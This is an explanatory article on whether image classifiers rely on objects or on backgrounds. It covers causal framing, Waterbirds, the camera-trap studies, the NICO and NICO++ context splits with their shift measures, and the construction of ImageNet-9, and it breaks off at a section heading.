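# Testing Whether Image Classifiers Rely on Objects or Backgrounds: NICO, ImageNet-9 and the Question of Causal Learning

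## What the tests ask about object, context and cause

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers collect many photographs that people have labelled (the training set) and adjust the program's internal numbers in small steps until its answers match those labels as often as possible. This is ordinary training, which research papers call empirical risk minimization. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set of photographs not used in training.

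Developers usually shuffle one collection of pictures and split it into a training set and a test set. Both sets then follow the same distribution, that is, the same mix of animals, places, cameras and weather, so a regularity in one also holds in the other. If most cows in the collection stand on grass and most camels on sand, a program that answers "cow" to green pictures and "camel" to beige ones will score well on both sets but fail on a cow photographed on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and adds that shuffling is something people do to data, "not something that Nature does for us".

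Context is whatever accompanies an object in a photograph: the scene, other objects and, in some data sets, what the object is doing. The foreground is the pixels of the labelled object, and the background is all the other pixels. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can change without the object changing, such as the association between grass and the label "cow". A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation.

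Two benchmarks measure how much classifiers rely on this shortcut. NICO sorts real photographs by context, so a tester can leave some contexts out of training. ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Noise or Signal* (2020), keeps the object and replaces its background.

### When the background is the better clue

Relying on the background as a shortcut need not be a mistake by the standard of ordinary training, as a small calculation shows. Suppose half the animals are cows and half are camels, and each picture contains two clues. The object clue, the animal's shape, points to the right class 80% of the time. In training, the background points to the right class 90% of the time, because nine in ten cows stand on grass and nine in ten camels stand on sand. The clues are independent given the class, so a cow with a misleading shape is no more likely than any other cow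 to stand on sand.

The clues matter separately only when they conflict. Take an animal that looks like a camel and stands on grass. By Bayes' rule the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\frac{9}{4},$$

so "cow" is the better answer, with a probability of 9/13 or about 69%. The mirror case, a cow-like animal on sand, comes out the same way. The best statistical rule therefore follows the background every time, and the shape of the animal never changes its answer. It scores 90%, and a rule that uses only the object scores 80%.

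Now let the backgrounds change while the animals stay as they are.

| Share of pictures where background and class agree | Background rule | Object rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 80% |
| 50%, backgrounds drawn at random | 50% | 80% |
| 10%, the training pattern reversed | 10% | 80% |

The background rule's accuracy equals the share of pictures in which the background agrees with the animal, so it beats the object rule whenever that share is above 80%. But even when it scores 90%, the background rule gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, and only cows on grass and camels on sand right. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and context where a model does worst, is therefore zero, compared with 80% for the object rule.

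Arjovsky and colleagues built a data set with almost this structure. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time, and then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of the pictures in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. After ordinary training, a neural network scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A rule based on colour alone would score 85% on the training data (averaged over the two sets) and 10% on the test data, so the network used shape only a little. A network given the same digits in grey scored 73.5% on the training data and 73.0% on the test data.

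In both cases the model uses the shortcut because it is the more reliable clue, but a model can also use a shortcut because it is easier to learn. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) represents cows and camels as lists of numbers in which the animal's own features fully determine the label, while the background is only correlated with it. The animal numbers are a hundred times smaller, however, so a model that uses only them needs very large weights to reach zero error, and methods guided by training error may rely on the background instead. Real photographs plausibly contain both kinds of shortcut, since a large patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow.

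Papers define "spurious" differently, and their definitions can disagree about whether a background feature qualifies. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In *Spawrious*, a benchmark of dog breeds in computer-generated scenes, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call a feature spurious if it often occurs with the class but neither causes the other. If cows always stood on grass, the correlation would be stable but non-causal, so only the second definition would count it as spurious. Lynch and colleagues also describe spurious features as "nonpredictive", which cannot be right for the training data. Grass is the best predictor available there, though it may stop being predictive in other data.

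### Context as help, and then as a hazard

Early work treated the background as a neglected source of evidence. Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, complained that most object recognition systems of the time threw the surroundings away. Their own system did the opposite. It measured edges of six orientations at four scales across the whole picture, compressed the result into 32 numbers, and estimated from these whether the scene contained people, furniture, vehicles or vegetation, without searching for any of them. On its test pictures it was right 82% of the time, and 95% of the time when it had to decide only on the half where it was most confident. (The 32 numbers summarize the entire picture, including the pixels of the object itself, so this is not quite a measurement of background alone.)

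People also use context to identify objects that are hard to make out. In a blurred street scene that Torralba and Sinha describe, viewers report seeing a car and a pedestrian, although the two blobs are the same shape, with one rotated 90 degrees.

The system once predicted people in an empty kitchen, an error that shows why later researchers came to worry. The guess is sensible if a program only has to decide where to look for people. If it must report what is there, naming a missing object from the surroundings alone is what Lynch and colleagues call a harmful use of a spurious feature.

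*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measures the hazard by testing a classifier at locations it was not trained on. The paper first illustrates the problem with three photographs labelled by a commercial tagging service. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and for another seaside picture the most specific label for the animal was "mammal". The measurements use pictures from camera traps, which stay in one spot and fire when something warm or moving passes, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture and no photographer chooses the view. A classifier trained at ten locations in the American Southwest made errors on 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from other locations.

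Another result from the same study suggests that background does not explain the whole difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, errors fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the error rates grew. A box still contains some ground and foliage, but cropping removes most of the surroundings, so something else must also differ between locations, such as lighting, type of camera, or the angle and distance at which animals pass. Training on all the available images from each familiar location, rather than a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

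The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues includes no camels, though later papers often say it does. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, says that Beery and colleagues trained a network to distinguish camels from cows and found that it failed on beaches. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed that as a thought experiment, citing the camera-trap study as their inspiration. The evidence behind the field's most familiar example is a handful of captioned photographs and a careful measurement of an effect broader than that of background.

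A direct test needs control over the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds data set by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

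After ordinary training, a standard network classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average (weighting the groups as in training) and 60.0% on the worst group, where chance is 50%. A rule based on the background alone would score 95% on average and zero on the worst group, so this network did use the bird. A version that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after a single pass through the data scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to the pure shortcut. The two networks differ by less than four points on average and by more than fifty on the worst group, so the averages alone show little of this difference.

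Researchers still use both data sets. *WildIng* (2026) uses the camera-trap pictures to test wildlife recognition across continents, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on Waterbirds and on a version with corrected labels.

### Which arrow each test cuts

Cows and grass go together, but cows do not make grass and grass does not make cows. A causal graph is a way of writing this down. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

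```
climate and farming  →  class (which animal)  →  object pixels
climate and farming  →  scene (which place)   →  background pixels
```

Climate and farming are a common cause of which animal is present and what it stands on. No arrow leads from the class to the background pixels, but the two are correlated through this common cause. The boxes stand for things in the world and whole regions of a picture. Arjovsky and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that causation holds between the things a camera captures, not between pixels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also doubts that causal assumptions hold for raw pixels, though they might for the hidden variables behind them.

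An intervention sets one factor and leaves the others as they are. In Arjovsky and colleagues' formal definition, an equation computes each variable from its causes and noise, and an intervention replaces one or more of these equations.

A background-swap test, such as ImageNet-9, is an intervention in this sense. The tester replaces the background pixels, which removes the arrow from the scene to those pixels and leaves the object pixels unchanged. If the tester draws the new background at random, it carries no information about the class, as in the middle row of the table. Waterbirds also removes this arrow in its training pictures, but then reintroduces a correlation between background and class, whose strength is known because it was chosen.

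A rare-context test acts earlier in the causal graph. The tester selects unedited photographs of animals in unusual places, which weakens or reverses the link between class and scene created by their common cause, climate and farming. The arrow from climate and farming to the scene therefore no longer describes the test data. But selecting photographs amounts to an intervention only if cows on beaches are otherwise like cows in pastures, and they may not be. Beach light is harsher, and the photographer may stand further away. The simple graph has no arrow from the scene to the object pixels, but a graph of real photographs probably needs one. The cropped camera-trap pictures also suggest this.

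The graph also depends on what "class" means. Here it means the animal that stood in front of the camera, so the class causes the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with an invented conversation in which one student argues instead that a classifier predicts the label a human annotator wrote down after looking at the pixels. In that case the pixels cause the label, and the background might even be one of the causes, since an annotator who sees a brown blur in a meadow may well write "cow" because of the meadow.

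### Three claims that a good score can suggest

If a classifier does well on one of these tests, the most modest conclusion is that its accuracy holds up under new backgrounds. But overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of animals on grass, where they stand out clearly, and 70% of the same animals on sand, with the same rates for cows and camels. If a test has equal numbers of each, the classifier's accuracy is 80% whether the cows are on grass and the camels on sand or the other way around. Yet moving the animals from grass to sand changes at least a fifth of its answers about them from right to wrong.

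Background invariance means that a classifier's answer for a given object does not change when only the background changes. Testing this directly requires images of the same animal in front of several backgrounds, which editing can supply but separate real photographs cannot. Invariance does not make a classifier accurate, since a program that answers "cow" to every image is fully invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about a predictor that uses no features.

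Invariance also requires no special kind of learning. If the object clue in the worked example were 95% reliable instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, the odds from the object would be 19 to 1 and those from the background still 9 to 1. The best statistical rule would then follow the object and score 95% whether the backgrounds were typical, random or reversed, even though nothing causal had entered the training. The background would still affect the rule's confidence, which would be above 99% when the two clues agreed and 68% when they conflicted. A test that records only the final answer would not detect this effect.

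The strongest of the three claims is that the model has learned causal structure, meaning that it represents which factors produce the image or the label as well as which factors occur together. Invariance does not establish this. The network that received grey digits could not depend on colour because the experimenters had removed it, and any understanding behind that decision was theirs. Nor does causal knowledge guarantee invariance. A person who knows that grass does not produce cows will still reasonably guess "cow" for a brown blur in a pasture. The causal claim therefore attributes more to the model than the other two claims do, but it does not imply them.

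Confusion between the second and third claims often starts with the word "causal", which can describe both an experiment and the model it tests. When a tester swaps the background and the answer changes, the tester has found a cause of the model's output. This is a fact about how the classifier works, and the same test would be just as sound on a one-line program that counts green pixels. If the answer never changes, the tester has still learned something causal about the classifier. Whether the classifier represents any causal relations among cows, climate and grass is a separate question.

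## Splitting real photographs by context in NICO and NICO++

A rare-context test needs photographs of the same kind of object in many surroundings, each labelled with its surroundings. Most collections lack these context labels. In ImageNet, a very large set of labelled web photographs, a Labrador on snow and a Labrador on a sofa carry the same label, so a tester who wants to keep snow out of training has to sort the pictures first. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) introduced NICO ("Non-I.I.D. Image dataset with Contexts"), a collection already sorted by context. I.I.D. means independent and identically distributed, the usual assumption that training and test pictures come from the same mix.

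### From photo tags to labelled contexts

NICO holds nearly 25,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and nine kinds of vehicle. Each photograph has a class label and a context label, such as "dog" and "on beach". Seventeen classes have ten contexts each, and the bus and train classes have nine each, for a total of 188. This total counts a context once for every class that has it, so "on snow" accounts for 16 of the 188.

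To find contexts, He and colleagues listed the tags that often occurred with each class name in YFCC100M, a public collection of tagged Flickr photographs. They dropped tags that went with only a few classes and checked the rest by hand. Then they searched Google and Bing for images using each class name combined with each of its contexts, and collected the top results. Finally, they screened the pictures by hand, keeping those that correctly showed both the class and the context, and tried to keep a similar number of pictures for each context within a class. They did not require the object to be in the centre.

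The number of pictures in a context is therefore a poor guide to how common that context is in the world. NICO has 280 pictures of dogs on beaches and only 158 of dogs on grass. This suits the dataset's purpose, because testers need enough pictures of every combination of class and context to impose a correlation between the two. But a picture that ranks high in a search for "dog on snow" probably shows both the dog and the snow clearly, so pictures in which the context is present but inconspicuous may be scarce.

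### Four ways to divide the photographs

He et al. describe four splits. Minimum bias divides the pictures at random, regardless of context. Under proportional bias, every context of a class appears in both training and test, but in different proportions. Under compositional bias, some of a class's contexts appear only in the test. Adversarial bias also reserves some of a class's contexts for the test, but uses those contexts heavily in the training pictures of other classes.

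Dogs on snow illustrate the difference between compositional and adversarial bias. Under compositional bias, no animal appears on snow in training, so the classifier has learned nothing about snow and a dog on snow is merely unfamiliar. Under adversarial bias, cats and horses appear on snow in training but dogs never do, so snow becomes evidence against "dog". A classifier that uses this evidence will do worse on dogs on snow than one that ignores the background.

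In practice the two splits overlap. For their hardest experiment, He and colleagues randomly drew seven training contexts and three test contexts for each class of vehicle. If "on snow" was a test context for trucks, any other vehicle class with snow images still had about a 70% chance of appearing on snow in training. An "unseen" context in NICO is therefore usually one unseen with that class, so the score can reflect a misleading shortcut as well as unfamiliarity with the context.

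Proportional bias needs a little arithmetic. The dominant ratio is the number of pictures in a class's most common context divided by the average number in each of its other contexts. With ten contexts and a ratio of $r$ to 1, the dominant context makes up

$$\frac{r}{r+9}$$

of the pictures. At 5:1 this is 5/14, or 36%, and each of the other nine contexts gets 1/14, or 7%. In a uniform test set every context gets 10%, so the dominant context is 3.6 times as common in training as in the test.

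This correlation is weaker than the one in Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds in training appeared on the matching background. If all ten animals shared the same ten contexts and each had a different dominant one, a rule based only on context would be right 36% of the time in training and 10% of the time in a uniform test. If several animals had the same dominant context, its training accuracy would be lower.

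He et al. trained a plain convolutional network (a network that slides small filters across a picture) on photographs of animals at a ratio of 5:1 and varied the ratio in the test.

| Dominant ratio in the test | Share of the dominant context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 2% | 37.17% |
| 1:1 | 10% | 37.80% |
| 2:1 | 18% | 41.46% |
| 3:1 | 25% | 42.50% |
| 4:1 | 31% | 43.23% |

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on the dominant context and the accuracy on the rest, so the five results should lie near a straight line. The best-fitting line puts accuracy at about 60% on the dominant context and 36% on the others, assuming that the same context dominates both sets. Some of this gap may come from the amount of training data rather than from a shortcut. The dominant context supplies five times as many training pictures of the class as any other context, so a network would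 probably do better there even if the context carried no information about the class.

The experiment with seven training contexts and three unseen test contexts comes closest to a pure rare-context test. With seven contexts, the dominant one makes up 5/11 of the training pictures, or 45%, at a 5:1 ratio, against 14% at 1:1. As the training ratio rose from 1:1 to 5:1, the plain network's accuracy on vehicles in unseen contexts fell from 37.07% to 33.73%. More than half of the fall occurred by 2:1, where the dominant context makes up a quarter of the training pictures. The dominant context may have misled the network, or the network may have seen too few pictures of other contexts, and accuracy alone does not distinguish these explanations.

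Training on more contexts also helped only modestly. When tested on all contexts, the network scored 40.61% with three training contexts per vehicle class and 44.03% with six. Adding a seventh did not improve the score.

All these figures come from a small 2019 network that He and colleagues used mainly as a baseline for their own training method, batch balancing. The network has five layers of filters, takes 64 by 64 pixel images, and was trained only on NICO. Even on a random split, it recognized only 63.0% of vehicles and 49.6% of animals. The 26-point gap between 63.0% and 37.07% does not isolate the effect of unseen contexts, because the experiments also sampled their training images differently.

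### An index of the difference between training and test

To check that the four splits really differ in difficulty, He and colleagues defined a Non-I.I.D. Index for each class $C$:

$$NI(C)=\left\lVert\frac{\overline{g(X^{C}_{\text{train}})}-\overline{g(X^{C}_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma\big(g(X^{C})\big)}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $X^{C}$ is the set of pictures of the class, and $g$ is a feature extractor, the part of a trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The tester averages each feature over the training pictures and over the test pictures, subtracts one average from the other, and divides by the feature's standard deviation over all the pictures. The index is the square root of the sum of the squares of these results. With only two features, whose averages differed by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, the index would be 0.5.

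The index's value depends on the feature extractor, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If a network's features do not respond to snow, the index stays near zero however much snow the tester adds. The index also grows with the number of features. If each feature differs by half a standard deviation, 50 features give an index of 3.5 and 100 give 5. He and colleagues therefore kept the same network design throughout and used the index to compare trends. On classes taken from ImageNet, the test error rose with the index, with a correlation of 0.95.

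The random split raises a harder problem, because shuffled training and test pictures follow the same distribution. The index should therefore be close to zero apart from sampling noise. With 50 features, 800 training pictures and 200 test pictures per class, noise alone would give a value of about 0.6, but He and colleagues measured an average of 3.85 for animals and 3.20 for vehicles. They attribute this to the rich contexts and unusual viewpoints in NICO, yet a random split spreads these equally over both sets. Overfitting is a likelier cause. An overfitted network computes more clear-cut features for its training pictures than for new pictures of the same kind, and it also makes more errors on the new ones, which would explain much of the correlation.

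When He and colleagues tested vehicles in unseen contexts, the index ranged from 4.44 to 4.90. Roughly two thirds of that value was present even without a change of context. The index still ranks the splits in a sensible order, but its absolute value is a poor measure of how much the contexts differ.

### What NICO++ changed

No context in NICO appears in every class. Even "on snow" is missing for birds, boats and airplanes. A tester therefore cannot follow the standard procedure in domain generalization, which is to hold out the same context for every class. Domain generalization is the study of how to train models on several known contexts or styles so that they do well on unseen ones.

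In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues built a larger collection that allows this. It has 80 categories: 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 others. All share ten contexts (water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark), and each category also has ten contexts of its own. The shared contexts are broad, so "water" covers swimming as well as being in a pool or river.

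The team searched for more than 32,000 phrases and downloaded over a million images. Two annotators labelled the category and context of each image, and the team kept only the images on which both agreed. That left 232,400 images, fewer than one in four. This check removes wrong labels, but it probably also removes pictures in which the object is hard to make out, where context is most useful.

In the standard test, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on four shared contexts and tested it on two others, repeating this until they had held out six contexts. For comparison, they trained the same network on pictures from the held-out context that were not in the test set.

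| Held-out context | Ordinary training without it | Training with it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 82.3% | 90.3% | 8.0 |
| Autumn | 81.9% | 91.2% | 9.3 |
| Rock | 79.8% | 90.0% | 10.2 |
| Outdoor | 76.8% | 88.6% | 11.8 |
| Water | 71.0% | 86.2% | 15.2 |
| Dim | 72.4% | 89.3% | 16.9 |

The network was ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. It had already been trained on ImageNet, whose web photographs may include some of the same contexts. It did much better than the small 2019 network, but the average gap was still 12 points.

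The gaps are largest for dim light and water, the two contexts that most affect how the object itself looks. Dim light darkens the animal along with the scenery, and water hides part of its body. Grass has the smallest gap, perhaps because some training pictures still contained it. Each picture in the test has only one of the shared labels, even if several would fit, so pictures labelled "outdoor" or "autumn" presumably contain plenty of grass.

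A second pair of experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of spurious correlation. Zhang and colleagues gave each category two dominant contexts and twelve minor ones in training, then tested it in contexts it had not appeared in. In the random version, a context that accompanied one category in training could accompany another in the test. In the compositional version, the dominant training contexts never appeared in the test, which removed that source of confusion. Ordinary training scored 74.2% in the random version and 78.0% in the compositional one. Some of this difference comes from the choice of pictures, because a comparison network trained on the test contexts also improved slightly, from 84.6% to 86.2%. The misleading correlations plausibly account for the remaining two or so of the four points. Even without them, ordinary training scored about eight points below the comparison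 network.

Later work often uses only a public part of NICO++, with 60 classes and six shared contexts. In *TaskVICL*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,080 test pictures from it and asked vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, to name either the object or the context from a list. Without examples, Qwen3-VL-4B named the object correctly 91.57% of the time and the context 38.89% of the time. InternVL3.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B had similar results.

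A good part of the low first score on contexts reflects overlapping labels, not an inability to recognize the scene. A photograph of a sheep on a rocky hillside at dusk could be labelled "rock", "dim" or "outdoor", and the image alone doesn't show which label the annotators chose. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B four well-chosen examples with each question, its accuracy on contexts rose to 63.70%, while its accuracy on objects rose only to 94.54%.

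### Covariate shift, concept shift and an error bound

Zhang and colleagues also proposed two measures of how a data set's training and test contexts differ. One measures covariate shift, a change in which pictures occur, and the other measures concept shift, a change in the correct label for a given picture, as when a circle counts as class A in training and class B in the test.

Let $L_{tr}(a,b)$ be the share of training pictures on which two labelling rules $a$ and $b$ disagree, and $L_{te}(a,b)$ the same share for test pictures. Covariate shift is the largest difference that any pair of rules $h_1,h_2$ from the class of models under study can produce between these two shares:

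$$M_{cov}=\sup_{h_1,h_2}\left|L_{tr}(h_1,h_2)-L_{te}(h_1,h_2)\right|.$$

If training and test pictures have the same distribution, every pair of rules disagrees equally often on both, so $M_{cov}$ is zero. If all rules are allowed and the two sets of pictures do not overlap, a pair can disagree on every picture in one set and on none in the other, so $M_{cov}$ is one.

For concept shift, let $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$ be the correct labelling rules in training and test. They may disagree on one share of the training pictures and another share of the test pictures. Zhang and colleagues call the smaller share $M^{min}_{cpt}$ and the larger $M^{max}_{cpt}$. If $\varepsilon_{tr}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{te}(h)$ are the errors of a model $h$ in training and test, then

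$$\varepsilon_{te}(h)\le\varepsilon_{tr}(h)+M_{cov}+M^{min}_{cpt}.$$

The proof takes two steps. The test error is the share of test pictures on which $h$ and $f_{te}$ disagree, and moving from test to training pictures changes that share by at most $M_{cov}$. On the training pictures, $h$ disagrees with $f_{te}$ no more often than $h$ disagrees with $f_{tr}$ plus $f_{tr}$ disagrees with $f_{te}$. Taking the steps in the other order gives the same bound with the other share, so the smaller one will do. A similar argument gives a floor:

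$$\varepsilon_{te}(h)\ge M^{max}_{cpt}-M_{cov}-\varepsilon_{tr}(h).$$

For NICO++, the estimates are 0.338 for covariate shift and 0.152 and 0.192 for the two versions of concept shift. A model with no training error should therefore get at most 49% of the test pictures wrong. The lower bound on its error is below zero, so the estimates do not rule out a perfect score. For PACS, a data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the lower bound is 0.537 − 0.325, or about 21%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift, which makes it hard, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable. By their estimates, NICO++ improves on NICO in both respects, since NICO has a covariate shift of 0.276 and a concept shift of 0.298.

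The mathematics is sound, but the estimate of concept shift is doubtful. Nobody can write down the true labelling rules $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two classifiers, one trained on pictures from the training contexts and one on pictures from the test contexts. If the second classifier is accurate in its own contexts, its disagreement with the first on test pictures is the first one's test error. The estimate then largely measures the error that the bound is meant to explain. People give a horse the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so an estimate of 0.537 for PACS can hardly mean that the correct label changes for half the pictures. The lower figure for NICO++ is better evidence of easier transfer between its contexts than of more consistent labelling rules.

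### Contexts that are part of the object

Many of NICO's contexts are not backgrounds. He and colleagues define one kind of context as an attribute of the object, such as its colour, action or shape, and give "white bear", "climbing monkey" and "double decker" as examples. Judging by their names, 32 of the 100 animal contexts describe the animal's colour, posture or activity, including half of the bear contexts. The bear contexts "black", "brown" and "white" hold 569 of the 1,609 bear pictures.

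Suppose a tester holds out the bear context "white" and trains a classifier on the other nine. The classifier has seen black and brown bears, and now has to name what are probably polar bears. If it fails, it may have relied on the background, since polar bears tend to stand on snow and ice. It may also have relied on fur colour or head shape, which are properties of the bear. Boats have the same problem. Their contexts include "sailboat", "yacht" and "wooden", so a split can test whether a classifier trained on sailboats recognizes yachts, even if both float on the same water.

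Such tests are useful because a classifier should recognize bears of any colour. But a low score on them is not evidence that the classifier relies on background, and a high score is little evidence of background invariance. Some contexts change the object and background together. For example, a flying bird has a different outline from a standing one and usually has the sky behind it.

NICO++ only partly separates the two kinds of context. Most of its ten shared contexts are places, seasons or lighting conditions. The category-specific contexts mix scenes with subtypes and attributes, such as peony, carnation and rose for flowers, pendulum clock and pocket watch for clocks, and cub and lioness for lions. The shared contexts, especially those that name a place, are therefore better suited to studying backgrounds.

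Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, studied networks that classify a picture by comparing patches of it with learned examples of parts, such as an ear or a wing. To test whether the learned parts lay on the animal or on the background, they needed training and test sets with different surroundings, which NICO is meant to provide. But they found that few of NICO's animal contexts represent distinct environments, so they divided the pictures by colour instead of by context label.

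Their split fits the question better, but it brings back part of the problem. Unless someone masks out the animal, its coat contributes to the picture's colours, so splitting by colour may also separate white animals from brown ones.

### New contexts or reversed correlations

Even when all the contexts are places, what a NICO test measures can depend on the split. *OoD-Bench* (2021), by Ye, Li and colleagues, distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, either the training or the test pictures have features that the other set lacks, such as a beach that appears only in the test. In correlation shift, the same features occur in both sets but go with different labels.

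Ye and colleagues start from a causal graph in which some features of a picture determine its label and others, written $z$ here, do not. A plane is a plane whatever its colour and whether or not it is flying. Let $p$ be the distribution in training and $q$ the distribution in the test, let $S$ be the set of features $z$ that occur in only one of them, and let $T$ be the set that occur in both. Then

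$$D_{div}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{cor}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are very rare in either set.

By this measure, NICO lies between the extremes but closer to correlation shift, with an estimated diversity shift of 0.11 (± 0.06) and correlation shift of 0.24 (± 0.08). The camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, whose test locations are new, have a diversity shift of 0.92 and a correlation shift of 0.00. For Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and digit reverses in the test, the values are 0.00 and 0.55.

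NICO's position, however, applies to a small subset that Ye and colleagues arranged to resemble Colored MNIST. They reduced the 19 classes to two, animal and vehicle, and used 4,080 pictures from four contexts. In training, nearly all the animals were in forests or on grass and nearly all the vehicles were on snow or beaches, and they reversed this pairing in the test.

The published estimate of the correlation shift, 0.24, can be checked against the number of pictures in each group. If the context label were the only feature that does not determine the class, the diversity shift would be zero, because each of the four contexts makes up a quarter of the training pictures and a quarter of the test pictures. On snow, animals make up 30 of 820 training pictures (3.7%) and 90 of 100 test pictures. The other contexts show the same 86-point difference in one direction or the other, so the correlation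 shift would be 0.86. The published estimate is less than a third of this.

Ye and colleagues estimate the shifts by training a network to tell training pictures from test pictures and then comparing the distributions of the features it has learned. If the network recognizes contexts poorly, the estimate misses much of the correlation. For Colored MNIST, the same calculation gives 0.75 and the estimate is much closer, at 0.55, presumably because colour is easier to detect than a forest. The estimates can also be very uncertain. For one medical data set, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 (± 0.80), although the maximum possible value is 1.

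On this NICO subset, a rule that used only the context would be right 96% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Ye and colleagues report that an 18-layer network with ordinary training and no pretraining on other images scored 72.1% on the test. The network must therefore have used the animals and vehicles a good deal, even though context was an excellent clue in training. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 29.9%. The two results are not fully comparable, because Ye and colleagues chose the settings for each data set in a different way. Telling a cow from a truck is also far easier than telling low digits from high ones when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

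Zhang and colleagues object that *OoD-Bench* assumes the labelling rule and the frequency of each class are the same in training and test. They also object that it requires the analyst to separate the features that determine the label from those that do not, which may be impossible. The first assumption is reasonable for photographs of animals, and reweighting the pictures can satisfy the second. The problem of separating features is more serious for NICO, where a bear's colour is labelled as a context.

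Other papers divide the same photographs differently and obtain another kind of shift. *EiHi Net* (2022) trains on eight contexts chosen at random, tests on the other two, and calls the result diversity shift. *DecAug* (2020) describes NICO as containing both kinds. Both descriptions can be right because the shift depends on how the photographs are divided. To interpret a NICO score, a reader needs to know which contexts each class had in training and in the test, and whether the other classes appeared in the contexts it lacked.

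## Swapping the background in ImageNet-9

In NICO, a dog photographed on snow is usually a different animal from one photographed on grass, with a different pose and lighting. Xiao and colleagues instead built ImageNet-9 by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A tester can then show a classifier the same object in front of several backgrounds and compare its predictions.

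### From 370 narrow classes to nine broad ones

Standard ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many as narrow as a single breed of dog. Xiao and colleagues grouped 370 of them into nine broader classes using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. In WordNet, a Labrador is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of carnivore. They combined ImageNet classes that shared an ancestor in this hierarchy. The nine classes are dog (116 ImageNet classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35), insect (27), instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). "Carnivore" must exclude dogs, which have their own class.

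The classes are coarse because too few ImageNet pictures had bounding boxes to fill the original narrow classes. Xiao and colleagues used these boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the labelled objects, to locate the objects they cut out. Pooling the narrow classes gave 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class, or 45,405 and 4,050 in total. A dog breed still contributes only about 43 training pictures on average.

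Broad classes change what the test can detect. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) points out that a toucan and a flamingo both count as "bird", so a classifier that confuses them when the background changes loses no accuracy. The same paper gives the vehicle class its fuller name, "wheeled vehicle", which excludes boats and aircraft. Their backgrounds are probably the most distinctive of any vehicle's. Backgrounds also reveal less about a broad class than a narrow one, since bird pictures include forests, lakes and open sky.

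Xiao and colleagues kept only pictures with exactly one bounding box. They also required that more than half of the box survive cropping, because classifiers usually receive a cropped picture. A box still includes some background in its corners, so they used a program called GrabCut to find the object's outline. GrabCut treats everything outside the box as background. It estimates which colours are typical of the object and of its surroundings, draws the boundary that best separates the two, and repeats this with better estimates. The researchers dropped pictures on which GrabCut failed.

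They then checked the test set by hand, removing cut-outs that included much of the old background or missed the object, and backgrounds that still contained a member of the class, as when only one of two dogs had a bounding box. They did not check the training pictures this way, so a network trained on edited pictures is trained on messier examples than it is tested on. The filters probably also left camouflaged animals underrepresented in the test set, because an insect the colour of its leaf is hard to cut out by colour. The background might help a classifier most with these animals.

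Finally, Xiao and colleagues discarded pictures at random until every class and every edited version had the same number. They also built a larger training set, IN-9L, from all the ImageNet pictures of the nine classes, with or without bounding boxes. It has about four times as many pictures, none of them edited.

### Eight versions of a picture

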